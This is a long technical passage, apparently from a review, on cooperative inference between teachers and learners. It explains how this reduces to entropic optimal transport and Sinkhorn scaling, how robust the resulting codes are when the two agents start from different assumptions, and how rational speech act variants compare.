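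To connect the two measures, Yang and colleagues average the size of the smallest teaching set over all hypotheses. The average counts as infinite if any hypothesis has no such set. For a square table of zeros and ones, it is finite only if the table is already a one-to-one code. In the path example, CI is 1 but the average is infinite, because no datum fits only "forbidden".

The expected teaching dimension, proposed for communication that sometimes fails, is the average size of the data sets that succeed in conveying their hypothesis. It needs to be read together with the transmission index. If one of two hypotheses can be conveyed by a short data set and the other cannot be conveyed, the expected teaching dimension is small even though communication fails half the time.

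### What the index leaves out

CI counts every misunderstanding equally, even though a robot that wrongly believes grass is allowed may ruin a lawn and one that wrongly believes it is forbidden just takes a detour. A robot that cannot tell which of two prohibitions applies may behave perfectly, but CI is still only 2/3. CI also averages over hypotheses with equal weight, however rarely each one comes up.

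The CI also does not include the effort of showing the data. A code that takes one example and a code that takes a thousand can both have a CI of 1. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes the teacher's effort for each datum in the cost function she tries to minimize, but leaves it out of the index that measures how well the two agents communicate.

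CI also doesn't measure whether people would use the code. The fixed point seems to describe people well in one case. Wang and colleagues found that, for statements such as "two of the apples are red", each number word comes to mean exactly that number at the fixed point, with a CI of 1. One round of reasoning gives a CI of 0.5 and matches people's interpretations less closely.

People who teach a boundary choose examples quite differently from what the teaching dimension prescribes. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable, labeled each one, and then showed the robot as few as they thought necessary. The two cards on either side of the boundary would have been enough in theory, but nobody started with them. Twenty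 people began with the most graspable object and six with the least, and participants showed about eight cards on average. Most said they had wanted to start with clear examples. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, so the experiment shows how people choose examples but not how well their choices work.

Khan and his colleagues argue that starting with extremes makes sense if the learner might be attending to the wrong feature, such as color. Two objects close to the boundary leave very few possible boundaries along the right feature and many along the irrelevant ones. A learner who picks at random among the rules that still fit will almost certainly pick an irrelevant feature. By their formula, this learner's error is 50%, the same as guessing. A pair from the two extremes reduces it to about 38%, given three irrelevant features and typical differences between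 the objects. By this account, the participants were teaching a learner with many more hypotheses than the single row of boundaries in the model.

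## Why is this an optimal transport problem?

The fixed point that the procedure reaches is also the solution to a minimization problem from optimal transport, a much older branch of mathematics. This explains why M leads to one fixed point rather than another, and it reveals an assumption about how often the teacher uses each datum.

### Moving earth at the lowest cost

Optimal transport began in 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Suppose we have several heaps of earth and several holes to fill. Heap i holds a share rᵢ of all the earth, hole j needs a share cⱼ, and moving earth from heap i to hole j costs Cᵢⱼ per unit. A transport plan P is a table in which the entry Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from heap i to hole j. Row i must add up to rᵢ and column j to cⱼ. These required sums are called the marginals. An optimal plan has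 the lowest total cost of all plans with these marginals.

In communication, the heaps become data and the holes become hypotheses. Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the teacher has hypothesis j in mind and shows datum i. The column sums are the prior p(h), and the row sums are q(d), which now means how often the teacher shows each datum overall. Dividing each column of P by its sum gives a teaching rule, and dividing each row by its sum gives a learning rule.

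Without further conditions, an optimal plan can be close to all-or-nothing. With d heaps and d holes, some optimal plan uses at most 2d − 1 of the d² possible routes. Such plans are also slow to compute when d is large. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, therefore added a reward for spreading the earth over more routes. He measured the spread by entropy:

H(P) = −[sum of Pᵢⱼ × log Pᵢⱼ over every i and j]

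The problem is now to find the plan that meets the marginals and minimizes

[sum of Cᵢⱼ × Pᵢⱼ] − (1/λ) × H(P)

The reward for spreading shrinks as λ grows, so the plan goes from spreading out almost regardless of cost when λ is small to being determined mostly by cost when λ is large.

We can solve this with Lagrange multipliers, which attach a price to each required sum. Let aᵢ be the multiplier for row i and bⱼ the multiplier for column j. At the minimum, the following expression must have a derivative of zero with respect to every Pᵢⱼ:

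[sum of Cᵢⱼ × Pᵢⱼ] + (1/λ) × [sum of Pᵢⱼ × log Pᵢⱼ] − [sum of aᵢ × (row sum i − rᵢ)] − [sum of bⱼ × (column sum j − cⱼ)]

Taking the derivative gives

Cᵢⱼ + (1/λ) × (log Pᵢⱼ + 1) − aᵢ − bⱼ = 0

and solving for Pᵢⱼ gives

Pᵢⱼ = exp(λaᵢ − 1) × exp(−λCᵢⱼ) × exp(λbⱼ)

The first factor depends only on the row and the last only on the column. The optimal plan is therefore the table exp(−λC) with its rows and columns rescaled until they have the required sums, and Sinkhorn scaling finds it. There is only one such plan, because the entropy term makes the objective strictly convex. In Cuturi's tests, this was several orders of magnitude faster than standard transport solvers. (If some costs are infinite, the best plan may contain a 0 where the cost is finite. Scaling then approaches the plan without reaching it, as in the path example.)

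### What the teacher and the learner pay

In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang and colleagues apply this to teaching by choosing the costs. When the teacher shows d to convey h, she pays

−log L(h | d) + S(d)

Here L(h | d) is the learner's belief in h, as before, and S(d) is the expense of showing d, such as the effort of a long sentence. If the datum makes the learner certain of h, the first term is 0. If it leaves the learner at 1/2, the term is log 2, or about 0.69, and if it rules out h, the term is infinite. The learner's cost is the mirror image, −log T(d | h) plus a term that depends only on h. (Wang and colleagues print the entropy without its minus sign, which would reward concentrated plans. Their results require the standard sign used here.)

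Suppose the teacher faces a literal learner, whose beliefs are the rows of M divided by their sums. Then exp(−λC) is L(h | d)^λ × exp(−λS(d)). The row sums and the factor exp(−λS(d)) only multiply each row by a constant, which Sinkhorn scaling cancels, so the only part that matters is M with each entry raised to the power λ. The learner's problem reduces to the same table because its extra terms only multiply each column by a constant.

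At λ = 1, the table is M itself, and scaling it is cooperative inference. This also holds for non-uniform priors. If P has row sums q(d) and column sums p(h), then T(d | h) × p(h) and L(h | d) × q(d) both equal P, so T and L satisfy both equations of cooperative inference. Yang and colleagues had shown the link to scaling only for uniform priors.

The teacher does not need to know how deeply the learner reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues note in *Supplementary Text of A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that the literal learner's table and the table of a learner one level up are both rescaled versions of M, so a teacher who scales either one to convergence arrives at the same plan.

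The same cancellation also limits the model. It makes the teacher's and learner's problems one problem, so, as Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto (2023) observe in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, the model in effect contains a single agent communicating with itself. The expense S(d) also doesn't affect the plan, as long as it is finite. A teacher who must use a datum a third of the time will do so however much effort it takes. Effort affects the plan only if the modeler builds it into q(d).

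### Greediness

With uniform priors, the table with rows 4, 1 and 1, 1 illustrates what λ does. Dividing M by 4 avoids negative costs without changing the optimal plan. The cost is then 0 for the first datum with the first hypothesis and log 4 for the other three pairs. Let p be the probability that the teacher picks the datum on the main diagonal. The plan has p/2 in both diagonal entries and (1 − p)/2 in the other two, so its total cost is log 4 × (1 − p/2).

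As p rises, the cost falls at a rate of log 2, and the entropy falls at a rate of log(p / (1 − p)). At the optimum these balance, so

log 2 = (1/λ) × log(p / (1 − p))

The odds are therefore 2^λ, and p = 2^λ / (1 + 2^λ).

| λ | Probability on the diagonal | CI |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.941 |

As λ approaches 0, every positive entry of M^λ approaches 1. If M has no zeros, then in the limit the teacher chooses data independently of the hypothesis, and the learner keeps its prior.

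As λ grows, the plan concentrates on the diagonals of M with the largest product, which Wang and colleagues call leading diagonals. Raising the entries to the power λ also raises the ratio between any two diagonal products to that power, so the influence of a diagonal with a smaller product shrinks to zero. The cost of a one-to-one code is the sum of −log M over its entries, which is −log of their product. A leading diagonal is therefore the code with the lowest cost, and in the limit the problem is again Monge's, without entropy. CI approaches 1 if there is only one leading diagonal, but if several tie, the agents keep mixing them and CI stays below 1.

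Greediness can help when the data barely separate the hypotheses. In the curve-fitting example with normal noise and a bump of 1, CI was only 0.51, but it would be 0.93 at λ = 10. However, greedier agents need more rounds. For the table above, shrinking the error by a factor of 1,000 takes a little over three rounds at λ = 1 and about 55 at λ = 5. Greedier agents are also more vulnerable to small differences between their assumptions, as the next section explains.

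For a table of zeros and ones, λ has no effect, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it. In the gravel example, no level of greediness can raise CI above 0.75.

A greedy transport plan also differs from simply picking the best datum for each hypothesis. Suppose a literal learner has these beliefs:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| d2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
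| d3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Hypotheses h1 and h2 have the same best datum, d1. A teacher who always picks the best datum makes them indistinguishable, so the transmission index cannot exceed 2/3. The leading diagonal gives d1 to h2, which needs it more, and uses d2 for h1. As λ grows, the index approaches 1. In their supplement, Wang, Wang and colleagues raise concerns about such collisions in robotics models that pick only the best action, especially when there are many hypotheses.

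### A map of earlier models

Wang and colleagues classify earlier models by the number of scaling rounds and the value of λ. One is Bayesian teaching, in which a teacher picks examples in proportion to how strongly they would make a Bayesian learner believe the hypothesis being taught. Another is the naive utility calculus, which describes how people infer others' costs and rewards from their choices. A third is the rational speech act (RSA) model, in which a speaker picks words by predicting how a listener will interpret them.

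| Model | Scaling rounds | λ | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical reasoning (Shafto and colleagues) | until convergence | fitted to data | probabilistic |
| Cooperative inference (Yang and colleagues) | until convergence | 1 | probabilistic |
| Bayesian teaching | 1 | 1 | probabilistic |
| Naive utility calculus | 1 | 1 | probabilistic |
| Rational speech act model | 1 or 2 | fitted to data | probabilistic |
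| Value alignment (Fisac and colleagues) | 1 | fitted to data | deterministic |
| Machine teaching | 1 | none, takes the best datum | deterministic |

The map simplifies the models. Shafto's model and the RSA model apply the power α in every round, whereas λ is a power applied only once. The two methods agree after a single round, or at any depth if the power is 1, as it was for Shafto and colleagues. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, likewise note that the transport account covers only one round of RSA reasoning, except when α = 1. In the entry for value alignment, "deterministic" describes only the robot, which takes the action with the highest expected payoff, while the human chooses probabilistically.

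Wang and colleagues call the one-round models approximations that are often far from optimal. This is true if the models are judged as solutions to the transport problem, but they were not designed to solve it, because a single round of reasoning does not require each datum to appear with a set frequency.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had mixed reactions to the paper by Wang and colleagues. One thought it "potentially the definitive paper" on the mathematics of the subject, but wanted it to explain how it went beyond two earlier papers on cooperative inference from the same group, which had already made the link to Sinkhorn scaling. The same reviewer could not see what the information theory contributed, and doubted that the equivalence used all the parts of the transport framework, including the entropy term. That doubt was partly justified, since the expense term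 cancels, but the entropy term matters because without it the agents would always be as greedy as possible. Another reviewer objected that the paper ignored game theorists' work on communication and asked whether the theory had practical consequences. A third wanted experiments on harder tasks, where nested reasoning takes too much computation.

### The closest table to M

At λ = 1, we can also read the objective as a distance. The relative entropy of P with respect to M measures how far P departs from M:

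D(P‖M) = [sum of Pᵢⱼ × log(Pᵢⱼ / Mᵢⱼ)] = [sum of Pᵢⱼ × (−log Mᵢⱼ)] − H(P)

The right-hand side is the transport objective with cost −log M. The recursion therefore selects the table closest to M in relative entropy among those with the required sums.

Wang and colleagues also interpret the solution statistically. Of all the tables we can get by rescaling the rows and columns of M, it gives the highest probability to a sample with the required row and column frequencies. They conclude that cooperative communication is provably effective in the sense that it maximizes the likelihood of belief transmission. But this likelihood measures how well a table fits those frequencies, not the chance that the learner understands the teacher. In the gravel example, the solution maximizes this likelihood, but the CI is only 0.75.

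### What the fixed frequencies do

With uniform priors, the marginals alone determine the perfect code in the original path example. The human must show pavement half the time and grass half the time. "Forbidden" is true half the time and fits only pavement, so it uses up pavement's whole share and leaves only grass for "allowed".

When the priors are unequal, the same requirement produces odd behavior. Suppose that walking on the grass is allowed on 90% of lawns, and the modeler keeps q(d) uniform. The human must then use the pavement in 50% of all cases. Lawns where grass is forbidden account for only 10%, so the other 40% must come from lawns where it is allowed. She therefore avoids the grass on 44% of the lawns where she may walk on it. The requirement might suit a teacher who has to use each flashcard equally often, but a person crossing a lawn has no reason to balance her choices this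 way.

The gravel result has the same cause. The two hard surfaces must account for 2/3 of all walks, but "forbidden" can supply only 1/2, so the rest must come from "allowed".

Sometimes no plan can meet the required frequencies. For example, with two prohibitions and only two kinds of path, "allowed" has a prior of 1/3, but grass must appear half the time and is consistent only with "allowed". The recursion still converges, but its teaching and learning rules no longer come from a single plan. The transport problem and the recursion therefore match only when M permits a plan with the required sums.

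Information theory offers a way to drop the requirement. The mutual information between data and hypotheses, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is

I(P) = H(r) + H(c) − H(P)

Here H(r) and H(c) are the entropies of the row sums and the column sums. Both are constants if the marginals are fixed, so the transport problem is the same as minimizing

[expected cost] + (1/λ) × I(P)

This resembles rate-distortion theory, which studies the trade-off between how much information a compressed message carries and how badly it distorts the original. Here the hypothesis is the original, the datum is the compressed version and the cost is the distortion.

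However, the rate-distortion problem fixes only one of the two marginals, as Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Communication Optimal Transport Approach to the Computation of Rate Distortion Functions*, so a designer of compression codes can choose how often to use each codeword. Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti (2023), in *On a Relation Between the Rate-Distortion Function and Optimal Transport*, proved that we can recover the rate-distortion function by solving the entropic transport problem for each output distribution and taking the best one. *A Revisit to Rate-distortion Theory via Optimal Weak Transport* (2025) likewise solves a transport problem for a given output distribution, then searches over output distributions. The model of Wang and colleagues includes only the transport step, without the search.

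We can see what the search would change by letting the human on the path choose her own frequencies while the robot stays literal. When grass is allowed and λ is above 1, she should walk on it with probability (2^λ − 2) / (2^λ − 1), which is 2/3 at λ = 2 and 0.97 at λ = 5. When λ is 1 or less, she should never walk on it, so at λ = 1, the value that defines cooperative inference, she stays on the pavement and teaches the robot nothing. Adding a gravel path doesn't change these results, because she gains nothing by spreading her walks over two equivalent surfaces.

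Zaslavsky and colleagues found something similar when both agents keep reasoning. In their rate-distortion version of the RSA model, the speaker's word frequencies can change, and the recursion converges immediately at α = 1. The speaker weights each word by the listener's belief times how often she already uses the word. By Bayes' rule, these weights give the speaking rule she started with. So at λ = 1, fixing the word frequencies keeps the recursion from converging immediately.

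### Loosening the constraints

Unbalanced optimal transport falls between fixing the data frequencies and leaving them free. It lets a plan miss its required sums but penalizes the mismatch. In *Generalized Belief Transport*, Wang, Wang and Shafto (2023) use it to place several kinds of learner in one space with three parameters. One sets the reward for entropy, and the other two set the penalties for missing the data frequencies and the prior over hypotheses. When the entropy weight is 1 and the prior is strictly enforced, an infinite penalty on the data frequencies gives cooperative inference, and a penalty of 0 gives ordinary Bayesian inference.

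In the path example, varying this penalty moves us smoothly from the literal pair to the perfect code. These figures use −log of the literal human's choice probabilities as the costs and equal use of pavement and grass as the target.

| Penalty for missing the data frequencies | Human walks on grass when it is allowed | Robot takes pavement to mean "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
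| 10 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| infinite | 1 | 1 |

An intermediate penalty thus has an effect much like a limited depth of reasoning, although neither agent stops early.

Strict frequencies change which hypothesis a learner settles on after seeing many data in a row. A Bayesian learner settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the true data frequencies. *Generalized Belief Transport* proves that a learner who knows those frequencies and enforces both marginals settles on each hypothesis with a probability equal to its initial prior. The learner then reshapes that hypothesis until it predicts the data correctly. The paper presents this as an advantage because the learner can acquire a hypothesis it did not start with. It is a drawback for communication, though, because the hypothesis the learner settles on no longer identifies what the teacher meant.

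Hao and colleagues relax a different assumption, that the agents share everything. In their model, each agent has its own set of permitted plans, and the objective penalizes any disagreement between the plans they choose. A parameter ε corresponds to 1/λ. If the agents know only each other's priors, the best plan for ε above 1 ignores the hypothesis entirely, while for ε below 1 the objective favors informative plans. At ε = 1, all plans that both agents adopt are equally good. Without a shared M, the objective does not determine which code the two agents should use.

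They implemented this with neural networks, treating the teacher as an encoder that turns hypotheses into data and the learner as a decoder that turns the data back into hypotheses. This also allows continuous hypotheses, for which no finite table M exists. In one set of simulations, the teacher used 100 data to convey points drawn from one, three or five overlapping clusters. With well-chosen parameters, the learner's reconstructions covered the clusters well, and nearby points tended to share a datum. Some of the 100 data were never the teacher's first choice for any point. In separate simulations with equal numbers of data and hypotheses and ε = 1, networks that started from different random settings learned different codes.

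## What if the two sides start from different assumptions?

So far, the teacher and the learner have scaled the same table with the same priors. Real agents rarely agree so exactly. For example, a robot's table is a designer's guess about how people behave, and the person crossing the lawn has never seen it. In this section, each agent starts from its own table or priors, but both still reason to the limit. Their rules then come from different limits, and we can score the pair with the transmission index. A later section covers agents who reason to different depths.

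### Small differences

In *Continuous dependence on A in the D1AD2 theorems*, Sinkhorn (1972) proved that the limit depends continuously on the table, so we can keep the change in the limit as small as we like by keeping the change in the table small enough. Wang and colleagues extend the result to the priors in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, provided the limit exists both before and after the change. A learner who estimates the teacher's table and priors from experience will therefore get closer to the teacher's plan as the estimates improve.

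Differences in priors can be fairly harmless. In the table with rows 4, 1 and 1, 1, suppose the teacher considers the two hypotheses equally likely while the learner gives the first one a prior of 0.6. The index falls only from 0.556 to 0.553. Whatever the teacher shows, the learner gives the first hypothesis more weight than it would with equal priors, which helps when that hypothesis is true and hurts about as much when it is false.

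Wang and colleagues also prove that, for tables without zeros, the limit is a smooth function of the table and both priors (it has derivatives of every order). The same holds for tables with zeros if the zeros stay where they are and some plan with the required row and column sums uses every positive entry. For bounded costs, *Quantitative Stability of Regularized Optimal Transport and Convergence of Sinkhorn's Algorithm* (2021) bounds how far the optimal plan can move when the marginals change. The cost here is −log M, which is bounded only if M has no zeros. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) examines stability when teaching takes many steps, which a later section covers.

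### Which entries matter

Some disagreements have no effect, because scaling cancels any constant that multiplies a whole row or column, and entries that lie on no positive diagonal do not affect the limit. So the human and the robot on the path could disagree widely about how well pavement fits "allowed" and still arrive at the same perfect code.

That agreement depends on the 0 for grass and "forbidden". Suppose the robot's table has 1,000 for pavement and "allowed", and also 0.01 for grass and "forbidden", because people sometimes misstep. The 1,000 is now on a positive diagonal, and the cross ratio is 1 / (1,000 × 0.01), or 0.1. In the limit, the robot takes pavement to mean "forbidden" with probability only 0.24, and neither change alone would have lowered the probability this far.

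In *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, Wang and colleagues compare two changes of the same size to this table:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix permits two codes, and the limit gives each a weight of 1/2. Raising the top-left entry from 1 to 1.5 makes one diagonal's product 1.5 times the other's. Each code uses three entries, so the ratio of the two weights is only the cube root of 1.5, and no entry of the limit moves by more than 0.034. Raising the top-right entry from 0 to 0.5 has a much larger effect because it creates a third positive diagonal, and so a third code, which pairs d1 with h3, d2 with h2 and d3 with h1. This code's weight rises from 0 to 0.155, and the weights of the other two fall.

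In this table, the new code's weight is at most half the new entry. The limit would be Lipschitz if it never changed by more than some fixed multiple of the change in the table. Wang and colleagues note that it is not Lipschitz in general, and the path example shows why. Suppose the human keeps the 0 for walking on forbidden grass and the robot replaces it with a small number ε. The robot's confidence in the correct reading then falls below 1 by √ε / (1 + √ε).

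| Robot's entry in place of 0 | Fall in the robot's confidence | Fall divided by the size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 999 |

The square root arises because the new diagonal runs through the entry for pavement and "allowed", which used to shrink to 0. The two entries on this diagonal are small and equal in the limit, and their product must be proportional to ε, so each is proportional to √ε. In the three-by-three table, the other two entries on the new diagonal were already 1/2 in the limit, so only the new one has to be small.

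For larger tables the root can be higher. Take a ten-by-ten table with ones on the main diagonal and just above it, and zeros everywhere else. It is triangular, so its CI is 1. Now put one millionth in the bottom-left corner of the learner's copy. This completes a second positive diagonal, made up of that corner and the nine ones above the main diagonal. If the second code has weight w in the learner's limit, the cross ratio requires

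(w / (1 − w))¹⁰ = 0.000001

which gives w = 0.20. The learner therefore misreads a fifth of what the teacher shows, because of a disagreement about whether something is impossible or a one-in-a-million fit. Continuity still holds, since a small enough ε would make the effect negligible, but "small enough" can be far below anything a designer could measure. The tables at risk include those that promise perfect communication.

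However, the two sides sometimes do better when they disagree. They score 0.91 when the human has 0 and the robot has 0.01, but they would score 0.83 if both had 0.01, because the human would also mix her signals.

### Agreement that turns into failure

Suppose a teacher wants a learner to pick one of two bluish-green tiles, A or B, and can say either "teal" or "turquoise". The two of them hear "teal" slightly differently:

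| | Teacher: A | Teacher: B | Learner: A | Learner: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Teal" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Turquoise" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The teacher's cross ratio is 2 and the learner's is 1/2. With uniform priors, the odds in each limit are the square root of the cross ratio, so the teacher says "teal" for tile A with probability 0.586, while the learner takes "teal" to mean A with probability 0.414. If p is the teacher's probability, the pair succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.485, less than the 0.5 they would get if the learner ignored the teacher and guessed.

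Greediness makes this much worse. At λ = 10, the teacher's cross ratio becomes 1,024 and the learner's becomes 1/1,024. The last column below shows a teacher and learner whose cross ratios also initially differ by a factor of four, but who favor the same code.

| λ | Both have 2 | Teacher 2, learner 1/2 | Teacher 8, learner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.541 |
| 5 | 0.745 | 0.255 | 0.846 |
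| 10 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.970 |

The outcome depends on whether the agents have the same leading diagonal, the code whose entries have the largest product. The teacher's leading diagonal pairs "teal" with A, and the learner's pairs it with B. As λ grows, each agent concentrates on its own leading diagonal, so they become increasingly certain of opposite codes. In the last column, the leading diagonals match, so greediness leads both agents to the same code even though their assumptions still differ.

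The initial difference can be small. If the correct table were all ones, the agents could reach these cross ratios by each misjudging every entry by at most 19%, with their errors in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues give an example with three hypotheses where changes of 2% are enough. Their original table has two leading diagonals with equal products, and in each altered copy a different one has the larger product. At any fixed λ, the two limits approach each other as the changes shrink. But if λ goes to infinity first, the limits stay a fixed distance apart however small the changes are, so continuity fails.

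Wang and colleagues also show greediness destroying a perfect code. The teacher's table has rows 1, 5, 0, then 0, 1, 6, then 0, 0, 1. The learner has 0.1 in the bottom-left corner instead of 0, which completes a second diagonal with the product 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3. The main diagonal's product is only 1. The teacher uses the main diagonal at every λ, and the learner recovers the right hypothesis with probability 0.41 at λ = 1, 0.32 at λ = 2 and 0.25 at λ = 3, falling towards 0. (They print 0.25 for λ = 2.)

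They claim that at λ = 1, the index for two slightly different tables cannot fall below 1 divided by the number of positive diagonals. That bound is correct for a shared table, but it fails for the tiles, where there are two positive diagonals and the index is 0.485 rather than at least 0.5.

### Simulations with random errors

Wang and colleagues also tested how much random errors matter in larger tables. They drew square tables with 25 to 400 rows from a distribution that makes most entries very small, and drew random priors over the hypotheses. They then chose 3% of the entries in one agent's table at random and increased each by the value of the table's largest entry. Both agents used λ = 1. For each setting, they used a million samples to compare agents who scale to the limit with agents who stop after one step.

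Full scaling was more robust than the one-step method. Its plans changed considerably less when the table changed, and its advantage in communication was greater with errors than without them. It was also more likely to beat the one-step method on larger tables. In a separate test on tables with 100 rows, the one-step method lost more as the errors grew. Results were similar for tables with unequal numbers of rows and columns. Full scaling probably does better partly because it removes any error that multiplies a row or column by a constant, while a single step removes only some of that error.

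Another set of simulations varied λ from 0.1 to 40 on tables with 50 rows and errors in 30% of the entries. The gap between agents with and without errors widened as λ grew. It widened faster when the entries of the original table were closer to equal, as we would expect, because a small error can then change the leading diagonal.

Wang and colleagues conclude that errors in the table do more damage than errors in the priors. The tile and prior examples above also suggest this, but the researchers' main comparison was uneven. They increased 3% of the table's entries by 100% of the table's largest entry, but increased 7% of the prior's entries by only 15% of the prior's largest entry.

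### Repairing a plan

Once an agent discovers that its table was wrong, it can start again and scale the corrected table. Wang and colleagues offer a shortcut that uses the smoothness result. The agent keeps its old plan and adds the derivative of the plan with respect to the table, multiplied by the correction:

new plan ≈ old plan + (derivative × change in the table)

The same method works for a correction to the priors. For the table with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), the probability on the main diagonal is 2/3, and it rises at a rate of 1/36 as the top-left entry increases. If that entry should have been 5, the shortcut adds 1/36 to 2/3 and gives 0.694, while the exact answer is 0.691.

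Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 random tables with 50 rows and between 2 and 200 columns. They measured how far the repaired plan was from the correct one, and did the same for the old plan and for the plan produced by one step of scaling on the corrected table. The repair worked very well for errors in the table, but helped only modestly when they moved some of the required frequency from one datum to another.

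However, the linear repair can fail badly when a table entry is near zero. The derivative for an entry includes λ times the plan's entry divided by the table's entry, which can be huge when the table's entry is tiny. Suppose a robot on the path has an entry of 0.0001 for walking on forbidden grass and learns that it should be 0.01. Its confidence that pavement means "forbidden" should fall from 0.990 to 0.909, but the linear repair lowers it to 0.505, so the robot would have been better off keeping its old plan. If the entry starts at exactly 0, the derivative doesn't exist.

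The repair also requires the agent to know the correction, and finding it is a separate problem. Hao and colleagues define weaker forms of common ground, but they too leave open how two agents establish it.

### Large and systematic differences

Wang and colleagues' theorems cover agents that have the same lists of data and hypotheses and whose tables and priors are close. Their simulations add larger errors scattered at random. The theorems justify a narrower claim than the one Wang and colleagues make, which is that their results put communication between "quite different agents", including parents and children, people from different cultures, and humans and machines, on a sound mathematical footing.

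Leaving out the true hypothesis is a different kind of error. Suppose people may walk on the grass only when it is dry, but the robot's table has columns only for "forbidden" and "allowed". On a wet day the human keeps to the pavement, and at the fixed point the robot concludes with certainty that the grass is always forbidden. Small changes to the table would not correct this, because it would still have no column for the true rule.

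Systematic errors are also likely in practice, because a designer who misunderstands how people give demonstrations will probably misjudge many entries in the same direction. If the error only rescales rows or columns, it disappears. Otherwise, it can push the robot towards a different code from the human's.

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) provides some experimental evidence on how much such mismatches hurt learning, although it studies a simpler kind of teaching. Objects were arranged on a grid so that nearby objects tended to share a label, and the teacher and the student saw the same objects in different arrangements. The teacher revealed one labeled example from each class, and the student had to label the rest. With machine teachers and 480 human participants, a teacher who made no errors but had an alignment score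 of only 0.3 did about as well as one who got 40% of the labels wrong but had a score of 0.8.

Neither side in this experiment reasoned recursively, so the results don't test the fixed point. They do suggest that a teacher's knowledge helps much less when the learner organizes the same objects differently. Participants also had expectations that the experiment wasn't designed to account for. When each class filled a column of the grid, several of them labeled the objects in tile-like patterns instead of giving each one the label of its nearest example.

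Sucholutsky and colleagues then simulated teachers who tested examples on a model of each student before choosing which to use. With one student, such a teacher did as well as one whose arrangement matched the student's exactly. When the students in a class all had different arrangements, average performance fell rapidly as the class grew, then leveled off.

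## Do other versions of the recursion behave the same way?

In cooperative inference, the teacher is only moderately helpful. In the path example, H1 still takes the less informative route a quarter of the time when grass is allowed. Linguists who model this kind of exchange often make the speaker favor the more informative option more strongly, and some have both sides always pick the best option. These models can all start from the same table M, but they don't all reach the same result.

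### Three update rules

In the rational speech act (RSA) model, the speaker is the teacher, the listener is the learner, and the data are words. The learner uses Bayes' rule, as before. The teacher's rule adds a cost C(d) for each word and a power α:

T(d | h) is proportional to [L(h | d) × exp(−C(d))]^α

In the Rational Speech Act model, the teacher follows a softmax rule, choosing each word d with probability proportional to exp(α × utility). The utility of a word is the logarithm of the learner's belief in the hypothesis h, minus the word's cost C(d). At α = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and at α = 1 the rule is the teacher's equation from cooperative inference, with q(d) proportional to exp(−C(d)). *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model* (Yuan, Monroe and colleagues, 2018) identified the α = 1 case with Sinkhorn scaling when costs are equal and the prior is uniform.

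The third rule is exact best response. In *Pragmatic Rationalizability*, Jäger and Ebert take the literal meanings of signals as the default, then repeatedly calculate each side's best response. Franke (2011) developed a similar model in *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation*.

| Rule | Teacher shows | Learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes against Bayes | each datum in proportion to the learner's belief in the truth, times q(d) | posterior from Bayes' rule |
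| RSA | the same, but with a power α | posterior from Bayes' rule |
| Best response | only the datum that gives the truth the highest probability | only the hypothesis with the highest posterior |

Under best response, both agents split ties evenly. If the learner sees a datum that the teacher would never show, it falls back on the datum's literal meaning.

Best response settles the path example almost at once. A robot that expects a literal human gives two-to-one odds in favour of "forbidden" when it sees her on the pavement. If it has to choose the more likely hypothesis, it chooses "forbidden" every time, before anyone has tried to teach. Franke draws the same conclusion about language. A listener can infer "not all" from "some" by assuming only that the speaker picks a true statement at random, because "some" is then twice as likely when "all" is false.

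### A power in every round

Row and column divisions leave cross ratios unchanged, but raising every entry to the power α raises every cross ratio to the power α. An RSA teacher does this in every round. If M has a cross ratio of c, then after k rounds it has become

c^(α^k)

The transport model applies its greediness parameter λ only once, so a cross ratio c becomes c^λ however long the agents reason. Three rounds at α = 2 have the same effect on the cross ratios as λ = 8, because each round squares them.

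To see the effect in isolation, take the table with 2/3 on the main diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere. It is already a fixed point at α = 1. The diagonal odds start at 2 and are 2^(α^k) after k rounds, which gives these probabilities on the diagonal:

| Rounds | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.586 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.543 | 0.667 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.996 |

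For any table without zeros, α below 1 moves every cross ratio towards 1, so in the limit the datum carries no information and the learner keeps its prior. With α above 1, every cross ratio other than 1 goes to zero or infinity, and a two-by-two table becomes a one-to-one code. Only α = 1 gives a graded limit that depends on how strongly M favors one code over another.

The graded fixed point of cooperative inference exists only at a single value of α, and nobody could measure α exactly in a person. In practice, a small departure from that value matters only for very deep reasoning. At α = 1.01, ten rounds move the diagonal probability only from 0.667 to 0.683.

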